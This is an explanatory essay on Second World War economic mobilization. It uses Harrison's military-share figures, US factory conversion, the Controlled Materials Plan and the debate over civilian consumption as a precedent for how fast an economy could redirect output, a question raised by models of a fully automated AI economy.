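# Second World War mobilization as a precedent for rapid reallocation of output

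## How much output went to war, and how it is measured

Between 1939 and 1945, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany redirected a large part of their output to war. Mark Harrison estimates in *The economics of World War II* (1998) that military spending peaked at between about 42 and 75 percent of annual output, depending on the country, and most of the shift took two to four years. Historians have studied these figures mainly to explain who won, but they are also evidence of how much of its output a society can redirect to a single purpose, and how fast.

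Writers on advanced AI have taken up that question because growth in a fully automated economy would depend on its reinvestment share, the fraction of output that goes into additional productive capital instead of consumption. In this hypothetical economy, machines do all the work of production, including making more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on US industry that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. In the model of *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, the existing economy feeds a fraction of its output into the automated sector each year. A larger fraction brings forward the date by which total output has doubled but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. In the war economies, governments shifted a comparable fraction by tens of percentage points in a few years.

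### National product, military share and prices

National product is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP) covers production inside a country's borders. Gross national product (GNP) adds what residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn inside the country. Among these four powers, the difference between GDP and GNP matters only for Britain, which had a large income from overseas investments.

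The military share is military spending as a percentage of national product. It counts only spending on goods and services, such as weapons, ships, fuel, and soldiers' pay and food. A government's total budget is a poor substitute because it includes pensions and interest on the public debt, which transfer money without using labor or materials. Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer (1942) excluded these payments in *Desirable Amounts of Taxation and Borrowing* when they calculated how much American civilians would have to cut their spending.

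Measuring the share of output that went to war requires using prices to add up unlike goods, such as tanks and bread, so the result depends on which prices are used. Current prices are those of each year, while constant prices are those of one fixed year, so that only changes in quantities affect the total. Harrison (2019), in the lecture slides *World War II*, treats the share at current prices as a measure of a country's willingness to give up other uses of its resources, and the share at constant prices as a measure of changes in relative volumes.

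The military share of output can rise when measured at constant prices and fall when measured at current prices. For example, an imaginary economy makes 10 tanks at a price of 5 and 50 loaves of bread at a price of 1, so tanks are half of its output. Two years later it makes 20 tanks and 25 loaves. Mass production has cut the price of a tank to 2.5, and scarcity has raised the price of a loaf to 4. Tanks are now 80 percent of output at the old prices (100 out of 125), but 33 percent of the same output at the new prices (50 out of 150).

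Something like this happened in the Soviet Union, where weapons became cheaper and food prices rose. The Soviet military share was therefore far lower at current prices than at prewar prices, and Harrison reports only the share at prewar prices. For the United States and Germany, the choice of prices makes almost no difference. Harrison infers that the same holds for Britain, because British retail prices and the economy-wide price level moved almost identically during the war.

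### The shares from 1939 to 1944

The table gives Harrison's figures for the four powers, as percentages. A dash marks a year for which he has none.

| Country | Share of what, at which prices | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GNP, current | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| United States | GNP, constant (1958) | 1 | 2 | 11 | 32 | 43 | 45 |
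| Britain | Net national expenditure, current | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | GNP, constant (1937) | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | GNP, current | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Germany | GNP, constant (1939) | 23 | 40 | 52 | 63 | 70 | – |

The German figure for 1944 is missing because Germany's national accounts are unreliable after 1943. Harrison writes that the share "probably reached three quarters" that year, before the economy collapsed. The 75 percent at the top of the usual range is this estimate, while the highest German figure based on national accounts is 70 percent.

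He measures speed by the largest change in the share over any two years. The Soviet share rose by 44 percentage points between 1940 and 1942, the British by 38 between 1939 and 1941, the American by 31 or 32 (depending on the prices used) between 1941 and 1943, and the German by 29 between 1939 and 1941. More than half of each rise came in a single year. Subtracting each year's figure in the table from the next year's gives rises of 33 points for the Soviet Union in 1942, 29 for Britain in 1940, 20 or 21 for the United States in 1942, and 17 for Germany in 1940.

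Starting points affect this ranking. Germany looks slow partly because it began early. Its military spending was already 17 percent of net national product in 1938, against 7 percent in Britain (Harrison 1988, *Resource mobilization for World War II*). The British figure for 1939 also averages eight months of peace with four of war, which makes the rise from 1939 to 1940 look a little more sudden than it was.

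Differences in the denominator are a bigger problem. Net product is gross product minus depreciation, the year's wear and tear on capital. Economists often value it at factor cost by also subtracting indirect taxes, such as those on sales. Both subtractions shrink the denominator and raise the military share. In the wartime United States, the gap between GNP at market prices and net product at factor cost was more than a fifth of GNP. The historian Berenice Carroll compared a British share of 64 percent in 1942 with an American peak of 42 percent. Harrison called the result "seriously misleading", because Carroll had used net product for Britain and gross product for the United States, and had counted repayments of prewar defence loans as British military spending.

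The table above has a milder form of the same mismatch, because the British row uses a net measure and the American rows use a gross one. As a share of net product at factor cost, which Harrison used for both countries, officially reported military spending in 1944 was 56 percent in Britain and 54 percent in the United States. Most of the table's 11-point gap for that year, at current prices, therefore comes from the difference in denominators.

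### Why a share is not a diversion

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output in peacetime, all for civilian use. In wartime, output rises to 150 units and the military takes 60, a share of 40 percent. Civilian use falls from 100 units to 90, a cut of 10 percent. If output had stayed at 100, the same 40 percent military share would have cut civilian use to 60.

Diversion means taking resources away from an existing civilian use rather than adding new output. In the example, 10 of the 60 units that went to war came from diversion and 50 from growth, a split that cannot be calculated from the military share alone.

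The military share of GDP rose for different reasons in the Soviet Union and the United States. Multiplying the constant-price shares in the table by Harrison's estimates of real GDP gives a rough volume of war output for each year. Soviet GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, as the German army overran the west of the country. War output still more than doubled, but the increase equaled only 23 percent of 1940 GDP. The rest of the 44-point rise in the share came from the fall in GDP. American GDP grew by 28 percent between 1941 and 1943, and the increase in war output equaled 44 percent of 1941 GDP. The United States therefore added far more war output relative to its initial GDP, even though its military share rose by less. GDP minus military spending, which is roughly what domestic production left for everything else, fell by more than two-thirds in the Soviet Union and by less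 than a fifth in the United States.

In a related calculation in 1988, Harrison compared the growth of output between the start of the war and the peak of the war effort with the increase in domestically financed military spending. Growth was large enough to cover about two-thirds of the increase in the United States, just over half in Britain and up to a third in Germany. Soviet output did not grow. The American fraction depends on how wartime output is valued. On the later series in Harrison's 1998 chapter, US GDP rose by 72 percent between 1939 and 1944, and the same calculation gives about 95 percent.

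The contribution of growth can also change as a mobilization goes on. Crum and colleagues observed that output rose by more than government spending did in the first year or so of the American defense program, which began in May 1940. Writing in 1942, they expected only modest further increases and thought output in the coming fiscal year would be about as high as it could immediately go. They underestimated how much more the economy could produce. On Harrison's figures, output grew by another 13 percent from 1942 to 1943 and by 7 percent the year after.

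A high military share of output can also overstate the loss to consumers, because the military budget covers soldiers' food, clothing and housing, which they would otherwise have paid for as civilians. Harrison raised this point about Germany, where the army was feeding and housing a growing share of the men. Part of the recorded shift from consumption to war was therefore a change in who paid for these necessities.

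### The five sources of war output

An accounting identity sets out where the resources can come from:

military spending = output + net imports − civilian consumption − civilian investment

Net imports are imports minus exports, and civilian consumption here includes what the government provides to civilians. If the left side goes up, something on the right side has to change. That gives five possible sources:

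- **Higher production.** People work longer hours, new workers take jobs, and the economy uses up its slack, the idle workers and plants that it can put to work without reducing other output. Some of this growth is an artifact of the accounts. National product leaves out unpaid work at home, so a woman who moves from housework to an aircraft factory counts entirely as new output.
- **Lower consumption.** Civilians eat, travel, heat and buy less.
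- **Lower investment.** The country stops building houses, schools and factories for civilian purposes.
- **Capital run-down.** Owners let buildings, machines, vehicles and stocks wear out or shrink without replacing them. In the identity this is the investment term again, pushed so low that it no longer covers depreciation. It deserves a separate entry because it has a limit: sooner or later the railways stop working.
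- **Supplies from abroad.** A country can pay for extra imports by selling foreign assets or by borrowing, or it can receive them from allies or seize them from territory it occupies.

In *How to pay for the war*, Keynes set out how to calculate the "cake", meaning the output left for British civilians. He wanted estimates of the largest output the country could organize, how fast it could safely draw on its foreign reserves by importing more than it exported, and how much the war would use up.

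The identity also shows that civilian use can fall without immediately lowering living standards, if investment absorbs the cut. In the economy whose civilian use fell from 100 to 90, the original 100 might have consisted of 85 of consumption and 15 of investment. With the military share at 40 percent either way, consumption can stay at 85 if investment drops to 5, but has to fall to 75 if investment stays at 15.

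### Domestic supply and total supply

Supplies from abroad also complicate the measurement, because a country's military spending can include goods it did not make. Britain and the Soviet Union received large quantities of American goods under Lend-Lease, a program that began in March 1941 and supplied allies without immediate payment. Germany drew on the countries it had occupied. The official figures include the American shipments twice, once as United States spending on national security and once as part of the recipients' war effort.

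Harrison dealt with this by calculating two shares for each country. One covers all the resources that a country used for its own war effort, wherever they came from. The other covers the resources that its own economy supplied to the war, whoever ended up using them. These are his results for 1943, as percentages of net national product:

| Country | Resources used for war, from any origin | Resources supplied by the domestic economy |
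|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 | 53 |
| Britain | 57 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 76 | 58 |
| Germany | 76 | 60 |

Britain ranks above the United States in the military spending column but below it in the domestic column, which subtracts net imports. Net imports were 10 percent of national income for Britain, 18 percent for the Soviet Union, 16 percent for Germany, and minus 6 percent for the United States, which exported more than it imported. This subtraction counts all net imports as a contribution to military spending, including wheat that fed civilians. Harrison therefore regards the domestic figure as a lower bound for the three importing countries and an upper bound for the United States.

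The Soviet figures are higher than the 61 percent in the earlier table partly because the denominator is net. They also rest on older estimates of Soviet output, which show a fall of 44 percent between 1940 and 1942 instead of about a third.

The domestic column is the relevant measure of how much of its own output an economy can redirect. In 1943, the domestic figures for all four countries were between 47 and 60 percent of net product, a much narrower range than that of the official military shares. The highest domestic figure in the series is 66 percent, for the Soviet Union in 1942.

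## American factories: how fast conversion went

Between 1941 and 1943, the military share of American output rose from 11 to 42 percent. The car industry, which had the country's most advanced mass-production methods, shows most clearly how factories made that shift. No carmaker was making military equipment before 1939, according to Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute. Correll's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (2013) reports that during the war the industry made more than half of the country's aircraft engines, a third of its machine guns and 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts.

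### Defense orders alongside civilian cars, 1940 and 1941

In May 1940, as German armies overran Western Europe, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. He appointed William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, to advise on industrial production as a member of a commission that had no power to give orders. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996), nobody told the commission which types of aircraft or tanks the country needed. Knudsen did persuade the big carmakers to convert 20 percent of their facilities to defense work, Correll writes, but they kept making cars in the rest.

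Manufacturers had reasons to hold back. A Senate committee had spent the mid-1930s investigating arms makers as war profiteers. Tax rules spread the cost of a new plant over 16 years, so a firm that built a tank factory for a short war could end up with an idle building and most of the cost still to write off. Congress shortened the period to five years in 1940, after the Senate Finance Committee approved the proposal by 11 votes to 10. Cars were also selling well, because rearmament was giving unemployed people jobs and money to spend. Gropman judges that industry simply preferred civilian customers to the government.

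The Office of Production Management, which Knudsen headed from January 1941, at first had no control over civilian production. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran a separate agency for prices and civilian supply, ordered a cut in future car output because cars used so much steel. Knudsen's office, where industrialists held most of the senior posts, disputed Henderson's authority. In August Roosevelt settled the dispute by giving Knudsen's office responsibility for civilian supply. The auto industry built more than 3.6 million vehicles in 1941, a total it did not match again until 1949, according to *The Year in Cars 1942* from Mac's Motor City Garage.

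A year and a half of orders had changed little by the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2025) calculates that barely 5 percent of real US defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by then. Factories had finished only about 1 in 12 of the 300,000 aircraft they would build over the same period.

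### The halt and the retooling, 1942

Within a few weeks of Pearl Harbor, the government ordered an end to civilian car production, a step it had avoided for a year and a half. On January 2, 1942, the Office of Production Management banned the sale of new cars and announced that civilian production would end within weeks, as the Evening Post's *Turning Over to War* (1942) reported from Washington. Two days later Henderson ordered carmakers to stop building civilian vehicles from February 1. Defense Media Network's *Automobile factories switched to war production as America entered World War II* reports that Detroit had expected the order but not the short notice.

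The last civilian Ford V-8 left the assembly line on February 10, and The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car* records workers there celebrating their new job building jeeps. Accounts of the industry's last car give dates between February 9 and 22. About 520,000 unsold cars went into a stockpile for drivers the government considered essential, according to This Day in Automotive History's *January 1 1942 ending civilian auto production for WWII*. Roosevelt asked Congress for $300 million to support workers who would lose their jobs while the plants converted.

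A carmaker could keep its buildings, engineers and much of its workforce, but its machines were harder to reuse because many did a single operation on a single car part. In *Conversion for War*, Geschelin (1942) compared the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac engine. The Allison's connecting rod took 93 machining operations, against 25 for the Cadillac's. Its crankshaft took 80, against 62, and its cylinder block had 17 pieces instead of one.

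The delay before first deliveries depended on the product. Existing plants could make most jeeps and army trucks because they were similar enough to civilian vehicles. Tanks took longer, and Chrysler had a head start only because it had agreed in August 1940 to run a new tank plant near Detroit, where it finished its first test tank in April 1941. Field puts the peak of mobilization for the whole economy in November 1943, 21 months after the last civilian cars were made and three and a half years after Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year.

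### Converted plants and new plants

Converted factories made only some of America's war goods. Wanek sorts these goods by the kind of plant that made them. Trucks, jeeps and small miscellaneous items came mostly from converted factories. Munitions such as explosives and shells needed new plants, because few civilian factories could make them. Aircraft, tanks and warships came from both kinds of plant.

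The government paid for most of the new construction. One of its main instruments was the Defense Plant Corporation, set up in August 1940 under the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. The Defense Plant Corporation bought the land, building and machines, and leased them to a company that ran the plant. Manufacturers had hesitated because they risked owning a useless factory after the war, and leasing removed that risk. The corporation financed some 2,300 projects, and published totals for its spending range from about $7 billion to $9 billion. Its largest plant, which cost about $176 million, made aircraft engines in Chicago under Chrysler's management, so some of the carmaker's war output came from a new factory rather than a converted one.

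Field estimates that all government-owned plant, including what the Army and Navy paid for directly, equaled about 8 percent of privately owned manufacturing capital in 1941. The figure rose to 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944, by which time the government owned a third of all manufacturing capital. The aircraft industry was also young, with the median plant founded in 1939, according to Ilzetzki's *Government Purchases and Plant-Level Productivity* (2020).

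According to Gropman, the United States first spent money and materials on building factories, whereas Germany got more weapons out of the plants it already had. Building factories first delayed American deliveries in 1941 and 1942 but made higher output possible later.

### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

Willow Run, west of Detroit, was the most famous of the new plants. The Defense Plant Corporation financed it and Ford ran it, aiming to build the four-engine B-24 bomber on a mile-long moving assembly line. Construction began in April 1941, and the first complete bomber came out 17 months later, in September 1942. The plant had finished only a few dozen by the end of that year.

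The trouble came partly from applying car methods to a product that kept changing. Ford stamped parts with hard steel dies, which suit long runs of identical parts but take time and money to alter. The Army, learning from combat, ordered 575 major design changes in the plant's first year, according to Correll. Stopping the line for each change would have left few finished aircraft, so the line turned out a basic model, and each aircraft then went to one of ten modification centers for the changes. The plant also struggled to find and keep enough workers in what had been farmland.

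Correll puts Ford's peak rate at 500 B-24 bombers a month. Ford's highest monthly output of complete aircraft was 428, in August 1944, and the difference may come from the kits it shipped for other companies to assemble. Over the war Ford built 6,791 complete B-24s and 1,893 kits, together about half of all B-24s.

The plant reached its highest monthly output about 40 months after construction began, when the national mobilization had already passed its peak. The established aircraft companies, which also expanded and adopted mass production, built more than 70 percent of the country's military aircraft.

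### Synthetic rubber

In early 1942, Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off the source of about 90 percent of the prewar American rubber supply. Rubber was essential to the army, and a single B-17 bomber used half a ton of it.

American chemists already knew how to make substitutes for natural rubber. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, recalls that his father, a rubber chemist, made the country's first synthetic tire in 1934 from neoprene, which DuPont had developed. On the advice of a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch, the government chose a different compound, styrene-butadiene, for its main program. The German firm I.G. Farben had developed it in the late 1920s and licensed it to Standard Oil of New Jersey. It was good enough for car and truck tires.

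The government financed the plants, and rubber, oil and chemical companies operated them. Output of this type of synthetic rubber rose from a few hundred tons in 1941 to just under 4,000 in 1942, roughly 180,000 in 1943 and 670,000 in 1944. The 1944 figure is about as much rubber of all kinds as the country used in a year before the war. The industry grew from almost nothing to full scale in about two and a half years, but the invention was more than a decade old when the program started. The wartime work was mainly choosing a process, building plants and getting them to run.

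### Machine tools, metals and the feasibility dispute

Each of these programs needed lathes, milling machines, presses and other machine tools to cut and shape metal. A 1941 Office of Production Management survey of the aircraft industry found that a shortage of these tools was the most serious obstacle to defense production. Money could not end the shortage quickly, because machine tool makers needed machine tools themselves to expand.

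Metals became the next limit. In March 1941 the Office of Production Management ordered aluminum producers to fill defense orders first, and it soon extended similar controls to copper, iron, steel, nickel, rubber and other materials. These controls used priority ratings, which determined which orders a mill filled first but did not limit total orders. Military buyers gave top ratings to more orders than the metal supply could fill, so a top rating no longer guaranteed delivery.

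In January 1942 Roosevelt set goals of 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks for the year. Industry delivered about 48,000 aircraft and 25,000 tanks. At the War Production Board, which had replaced Knudsen's office that January, the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan compared the military program with forecasts of national product and with the available materials, plants and labor. They concluded that the program was too large. They also argued that excessive goals would reduce the output of finished weapons, because half-built factories and unmatched parts would tie up metal that other plants needed.

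General Brehon Somervell, who headed Army supply, rejected the analysis, and the argument became known as the feasibility dispute. In the autumn of 1942, the military program for 1943 totaled roughly $93 billion in munitions and construction, while the board's economists estimated that about $75 billion was possible. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the program to about $80 billion.

Kuznets had not always been right. Ilzetzki notes that he had also judged the 1940 target of 50,000 aircraft a year to be beyond the country's capacity, but the industry built 96,000 in 1944. Over four years the country could build new aircraft plants, whereas his other forecast covered a single year, in which the country had to divide up the steel, copper and machines it already had or would soon get.

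The Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942, replaced the contest between ratings with a budget for steel, copper and aluminum. It worked in four steps, repeated every quarter:

1. Each agency that wanted goods, such as the Army, the Navy or the office for civilian supply, stated how much of each metal its programs would need.
2. The War Production Board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency a fixed allotment.
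3. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed parts of it down to their subcontractors.
4. A manufacturer placed its order with a mill by citing its allotment, and the mill could count on there being enough metal to cover all such orders.

An agency that wanted more tanks now had to give up metal from one of its own programs instead of claiming a higher priority. Controlling three metals was enough to steer most of industry, because almost every weapon and machine contained at least one of them. But the plan took full effect only in July 1943, four months before mobilization peaked, and most of the rise in the military share had already happened under the cruder priority system.

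### Did factories become more productive?

Wartime output could have grown because factories added workers and machines or because they used them better, and records for individual products seem to support the second explanation. In shipyards building Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessel, labor hours per ship fell by roughly 12 to 24 percent with each doubling of the number built. Aircraft plants had similar learning curves, which economists later treated as standard evidence of "learning by doing", the idea that producers become more efficient simply by producing.

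Ilzetzki (2021), in *Learning by Necessity*, doubts that the correlation between experience and productivity shows the effect of experience. A plant that becomes more productive for any reason will also have built more aircraft, so productivity may cause the experience. Ilzetzki reproduces the traditional calculation and finds that 1 percent more cumulative output is associated with about 0.3 to 0.4 percent more output per hour. When the calculation accounts for how productive the plant already was, the figure drops to 0.014 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

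Ilzetzki then looks for changes in demand unrelated to a plant's own efficiency. His data are monthly reports from 61 plants that built 83 aircraft models. The military's needs shifted between broad types of aircraft during the war. In 1943, for example, heavy losses of unescorted bombers led commanders to assign fighters to protect them. A plant that specialized in one type gained or lost orders for strategic reasons, and he uses these shifts to estimate the effect of demand on productivity. In the 2021 version of the paper, 1 percent more demand raises total factor productivity, the output from a given combination of labor and capital, by about 0.2 percent. The estimate in the 2020 draft was a third of a percent.

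How a plant met new orders depended on how busy it already was. Plants with slack ran their machines for more of the week, while those already near capacity raised productivity, which Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity". They adopted more mass-production methods and subcontracted more of the work. Ilzetzki's claim is about the effect of an extra order. Total growth in output per worker between January 1943 and January 1945 was higher in the plants that had used their capital less intensively, at 127 percent, than in the others, at 104 percent.

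Field reaches the opposite conclusion for manufacturing as a whole. He accepts that costs fell for many individual products, but argues that the sudden change in what factories made reduced efficiency by more than learning restored. Suppose a plant cuts the labor needed for a bomber from 100 hours to 40. It then switches to a new model of equal military value, which takes 120 hours at first and 60 after some practice. Hours per bomber fall almost every month, yet the plant ends up a third less productive than it was just before the switch. Ilzetzki's own data contain such cases. Productivity dropped when Douglas Aircraft moved production of a transport plane from California to a new plant in Chicago, and again when a San Diego plant added a naval version of the B-24.

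Field estimates that manufacturing productivity fell 1.40 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, or about 9 percent in total, after growing 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. He compares 1941 and 1948, which he treats as peacetime years, to avoid wartime prices. He divides the value of manufacturing output by consumer price indexes to get real output, measures labor by full-time workers and weekly hours, and includes government-owned plant in capital. He then calculates productivity growth by subtracting 70 percent of labor growth and 30 percent of capital growth from output growth.

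This result partly reflects the decision to count war plants as productive capital in 1948, when some of them had little civilian use. But on Field's figures, there would still be a decline of about half a percent a year if government-owned plant were left out altogether.

His estimates for the war years are less certain, as he acknowledges. Munitions made up about 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944, and no market set their prices. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen, but if it was worth only two, prices had risen by half and real output was correspondingly lower. The more optimistic official figures have the same weakness. Commerce Department statisticians assumed during the war that munitions prices were flat, and by 1944 more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was estimated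 from hours worked, with an allowance for assumed productivity growth.

Rockoff, responding to Field in the same 2025 symposium, accepts that productivity fell but suggests that the war may have helped later growth by making engineers and managers more confident. He tested the idea on his father's patents and found no sign that specific wartime discoveries led to the later ones. Field replies that an effect on confidence is hard to evaluate, and that overconfidence after 1945 may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Vietnam War. Rockoff also concludes from Field's work that if the arms output of the 1940s came from hard work and a great deal of money, not from a miracle, a country could do something similar again, for example to replace fossil fuels.

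### Whether the United States could do it again

Defense analysts writing in 2026 are more doubtful, at least about weapons. In *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Todd Harrison (2026) argues that a large industrial base with spare capacity and supply chains largely insulated from foreign disruption helped mobilization in the 1940s, and that both would be hard to recreate. He expects specialized suppliers, scarce skills, software integration and critical materials to delay a modern mobilization more than final assembly would. Converting a car plant would add floor space and assembly workers but would not remove those limits.

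Wanek is more hopeful about conversion, within limits. He suggests that commercial manufacturers could mass-produce simple equipment and work as subcontractors on complex weapons. He wants a dedicated agency with clear legal authority, and thinks the $131 million proposed for a reserve network of civilian manufacturers is far too little.

Early steps in 2026 look more like 1940 than 1942. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Wants GM, Ford To Build Weapons As Iran War Drains Stockpiles* reported that Pentagon officials held preliminary talks with General Motors and Ford about weapons production in the spring, but that the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to produce critical goods. Under a separate agreement, Lockheed Martin planned to raise its yearly output of Patriot interceptor missiles from 600 to 2,000 over seven years. That schedule comes from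 negotiated contracts, so it is weak evidence of what a government with wartime powers could achieve. In November, *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford* (Betz, 2026) described further preliminary talks, this time about drone parts, in which profit margins remained an obstacle.

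## American civilians: whether they consumed less

By 1944 the military was taking more than 40 percent of American output, and carmakers had built no civilian cars for two years. Economic historians still disagree about whether this reduced civilian consumption, because output also grew enormously and wartime prices are a poor guide to what money could buy.

### The official record

The table shows output and consumption at constant prices. The first three rows are percentages of total output in 1939, and the last is a percentage of consumption in 1939.

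| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (GNP) | 100 | 109 | 126 | 142 | 161 | 173 | 170 |
| Military output | 1 | 2 | 14 | 46 | 69 | 78 | – |
| All other output | 99 | 106 | 112 | 97 | 92 | 95 | – |
| Private consumption | 100 | 105 | 113 | 110 | 113 | 116 | 123 |

Total output is a government series that Higgs (1992) prints alongside several alternative estimates in *Wartime Prosperity?*. Military output is Harrison's constant-price share of that total, which he gives only up to 1944. All other output is the remainder. The last row comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real personal consumption expenditures*, part of the US national accounts. Because of rounding, the parts don't always add up to the total.

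Consumption held up better than other civilian output mainly because most of the cut fell on investment. Real private investment fell by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943, according to Higgs, and never rose above 55 percent of its 1941 level during the war.

The population was growing by a little over 1 percent a year, so consumption per head rose more slowly than total consumption. According to official figures, consumption per head in 1944 was about 10 percent higher than in 1939, 5 percent higher than in 1940, and about the same as in 1941.

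### The case that war output was additional

The economist J. W. Mason argues in *Guns and Ice Cream* that essentially none of the increase in military production came at the expense of civilian output. In the figures he takes from Hugh Rockoff's chapter in Harrison's 1998 volume, annual military production rose by about 80 percent of prewar GDP between 1939 and 1944, while civilian production fell by less than 4 percent of prewar GDP.

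Mason also argues that rationing is weak evidence of scarcity. Total civilian wages and salaries were 170 percent higher in 1944 than in 1940, while consumption per head was only 5 percent higher. At fixed prices, people wanted to buy far more than the shops had, including goods whose supply had grown.

Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate*, concludes that the country overcame its wartime scarcities without a major deterioration in living standards. He says the wording is deliberately vague because historians dispute what happened to living standards, and he agrees with Higgs that the official statistics are misleading. But he thinks that "the basics were there", above all food.

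### The case against wartime prosperity

Higgs argues that both consumption and investment fell during the mobilization, which he describes as "a classic case of guns displacing both butter and churns". In his view, the United States had a command economy from 1942 to 1945, in which ordinary measures of prosperity lost their usual meaning. Unemployment almost disappeared, but the armed forces had taken in the equivalent of 22 percent of the prewar labor force. From 1943 to 1945, about 40 percent of all workers, including soldiers, worked for the war and made nothing consumers could use.

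He finds that consumption per head was lower during the war than in 1941, when the economy was already recovering fast. He accepts that civilians were probably better off on average during the war than in the 1930s, but disputes the popular belief that Americans "had never had it so good".

Price Fishback, an economic historian, largely agrees in a column for VoxEU. He describes the war as a sacrifice in which most Americans gave up their normal consumption and worked longer and harder. He writes that consumption per person, corrected for the true rise in prices, was lower throughout the war than in 1940. This goes a little further than Higgs's estimates, which put consumption per person at its 1940 level in 1942 and about 2 percent above that level in 1945.

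### How official prices understated inflation

Statisticians calculate real consumption by dividing what people spend by a price index. If the index misses part of a price rise, the result is too high. From 1942 the government fixed the prices of most consumer goods, which gave sellers a reason to raise prices in ways the index didn't record.

Some sellers turned to the black market. Rockoff describes "meat easies", named after the illegal bars of Prohibition, where customers could buy meat without ration tickets. Others cut quality. Candy bars shrank and contained cheaper ingredients, and landlords with controlled rents put off repairs.

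Officials worried most about "forced uptrading", in which manufacturers stopped making their cheapest lines because these earned the lowest profits. Suppose a family usually buys two shirts at $1 each. The maker drops that line, so the family buys one better shirt for $2. If the better shirt also cost $2 before the war, the price index shows no inflation and the family's real consumption appears unchanged, although it has one shirt instead of two. The better shirt is worth more than one cheap shirt, but the family would rather have had two cheap ones.

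Higgs corrects for hidden inflation with a price index by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz. The calculation for 1941 to 1944 has three steps:

1. Americans spent $608 per person in 1941 and $785 in 1944, according to DBnomics' *Personal consumption expenditures*, a copy of the official data. Spending therefore rose by 29 percent.
2. Official consumption per head hardly changed, so the official price rise must have been about 30 percent. The Friedman and Schwartz index rose from 109.1 to 150.0, or by 37.5 percent.
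3. Dividing 1.29 by 1.375 gives 0.94, so real consumption per head fell by about 6 percent.

Whether American civilians consumed less depends on which correction to the official price index is right. For 1944, Friedman and Schwartz found that the index for net national product was 7.7 percent too low. Geofrey Mills and Rockoff put the error at 4.9 percent, which Higgs considers too small to be credible. Kuznets's figure was 13.4 percent, but it came from an index for all of GNP and partly reflected the overpricing of weapons, so it can't safely be applied to consumer goods.

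The Friedman and Schwartz index has a similar weakness, because it also covers more than consumption. Higgs acknowledges this but thinks the index probably still understates consumer inflation, since munitions prices rose much less than civilian ones. An error of about 5 percent would cancel the official rise in consumption per head between 1940 and 1944. According to Mason, Rockoff's preferred estimate still shows a modest increase over that period.

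The choice of population figure matters about as much as the choice of price index. The number of civilians fell by nearly 5 million between 1941 and 1944, as Higgs concedes in a footnote, while the total population grew. Dividing consumption by civilians alone would turn his 6 percent fall into roughly no change. That overstates how well civilians did, because soldiers also bought consumer goods with their pay, but dividing by the whole population understates it. Higgs finds the adjustment unsettling because it makes civilians look better off as a result of the government sending millions of others to war.

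### Whether weapons belong in the measure

Estimates of total output differ much more than estimates of consumption. Real GNP in 1944 was 93 percent above its 1939 level in the latest official series available to Higgs, and 73 percent above it in the older series in the table above. After the war Kuznets, who had helped invent national accounting, estimated the increase at 36 percent. His figure was lower because he corrected for overpriced weapons and left out soldiers' pay and upkeep.

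These numbers depend on whether military spending buys a final good, which people want for its own sake, or an intermediate good, which is only a means to something else. National product is supposed to count only final goods. In peacetime, Kuznets counted government spending only if it supplied consumers or added to the stock of capital. He made an exception for a war of national survival, because he thought victory was then temporarily at least as important a goal as individual welfare.

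Higgs rejects the exception because he considers defense a cost of keeping a society going, and a rise in that cost doesn't make anyone richer. William Nordhaus and James Tobin had earlier removed all defense spending from their measure of economic welfare for a similar reason, and Higgs does the same for the 1940s. His series for output without war goods peaks at 119 percent of the 1939 level in 1941, falls to 102 percent in 1943 and recovers to 105 percent in 1944. He admits that it may deduct too much, because some military buildings and equipment later produced civilian goods.

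Higgs is right to leave weapons out of a measure of living standards. But a measure of how much an economy can produce for a chosen purpose has to include them, because the government had chosen to produce weapons. Higgs objects to that measure as well, because he argues that any total of unlike goods is arbitrary without free market prices. This argument also weakens his own estimates of civilian output and consumption, which depend on controlled prices.

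### Which goods disappeared

Counting physical goods avoids most of these problems. Civilians used about 3 percent more food in 1944 than in 1941, according to tables in the Department of Agriculture's *Supplement for 1961 to Consumption of Food in the United States* (1962). Over the same years, the military's share of all farm products in use rose from 1.5 to 10.8 percent. There was enough for both because the total supply grew by 19 percent.

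Quantities can also be misleading, as with meat. Mason reports that civilian consumption rose from 142 pounds per person in 1940 to 154 pounds in 1944. An official outlook summarized in *Time* put the 1944 figure at 135 to 145 pounds, which would mean little or no increase. The mix also got worse. Most steak went to army bases, and butchers sold civilians lower-quality cuts, pork, poultry and fish, according to HuffPost's *How World War II Changed The Way Americans Ate*.

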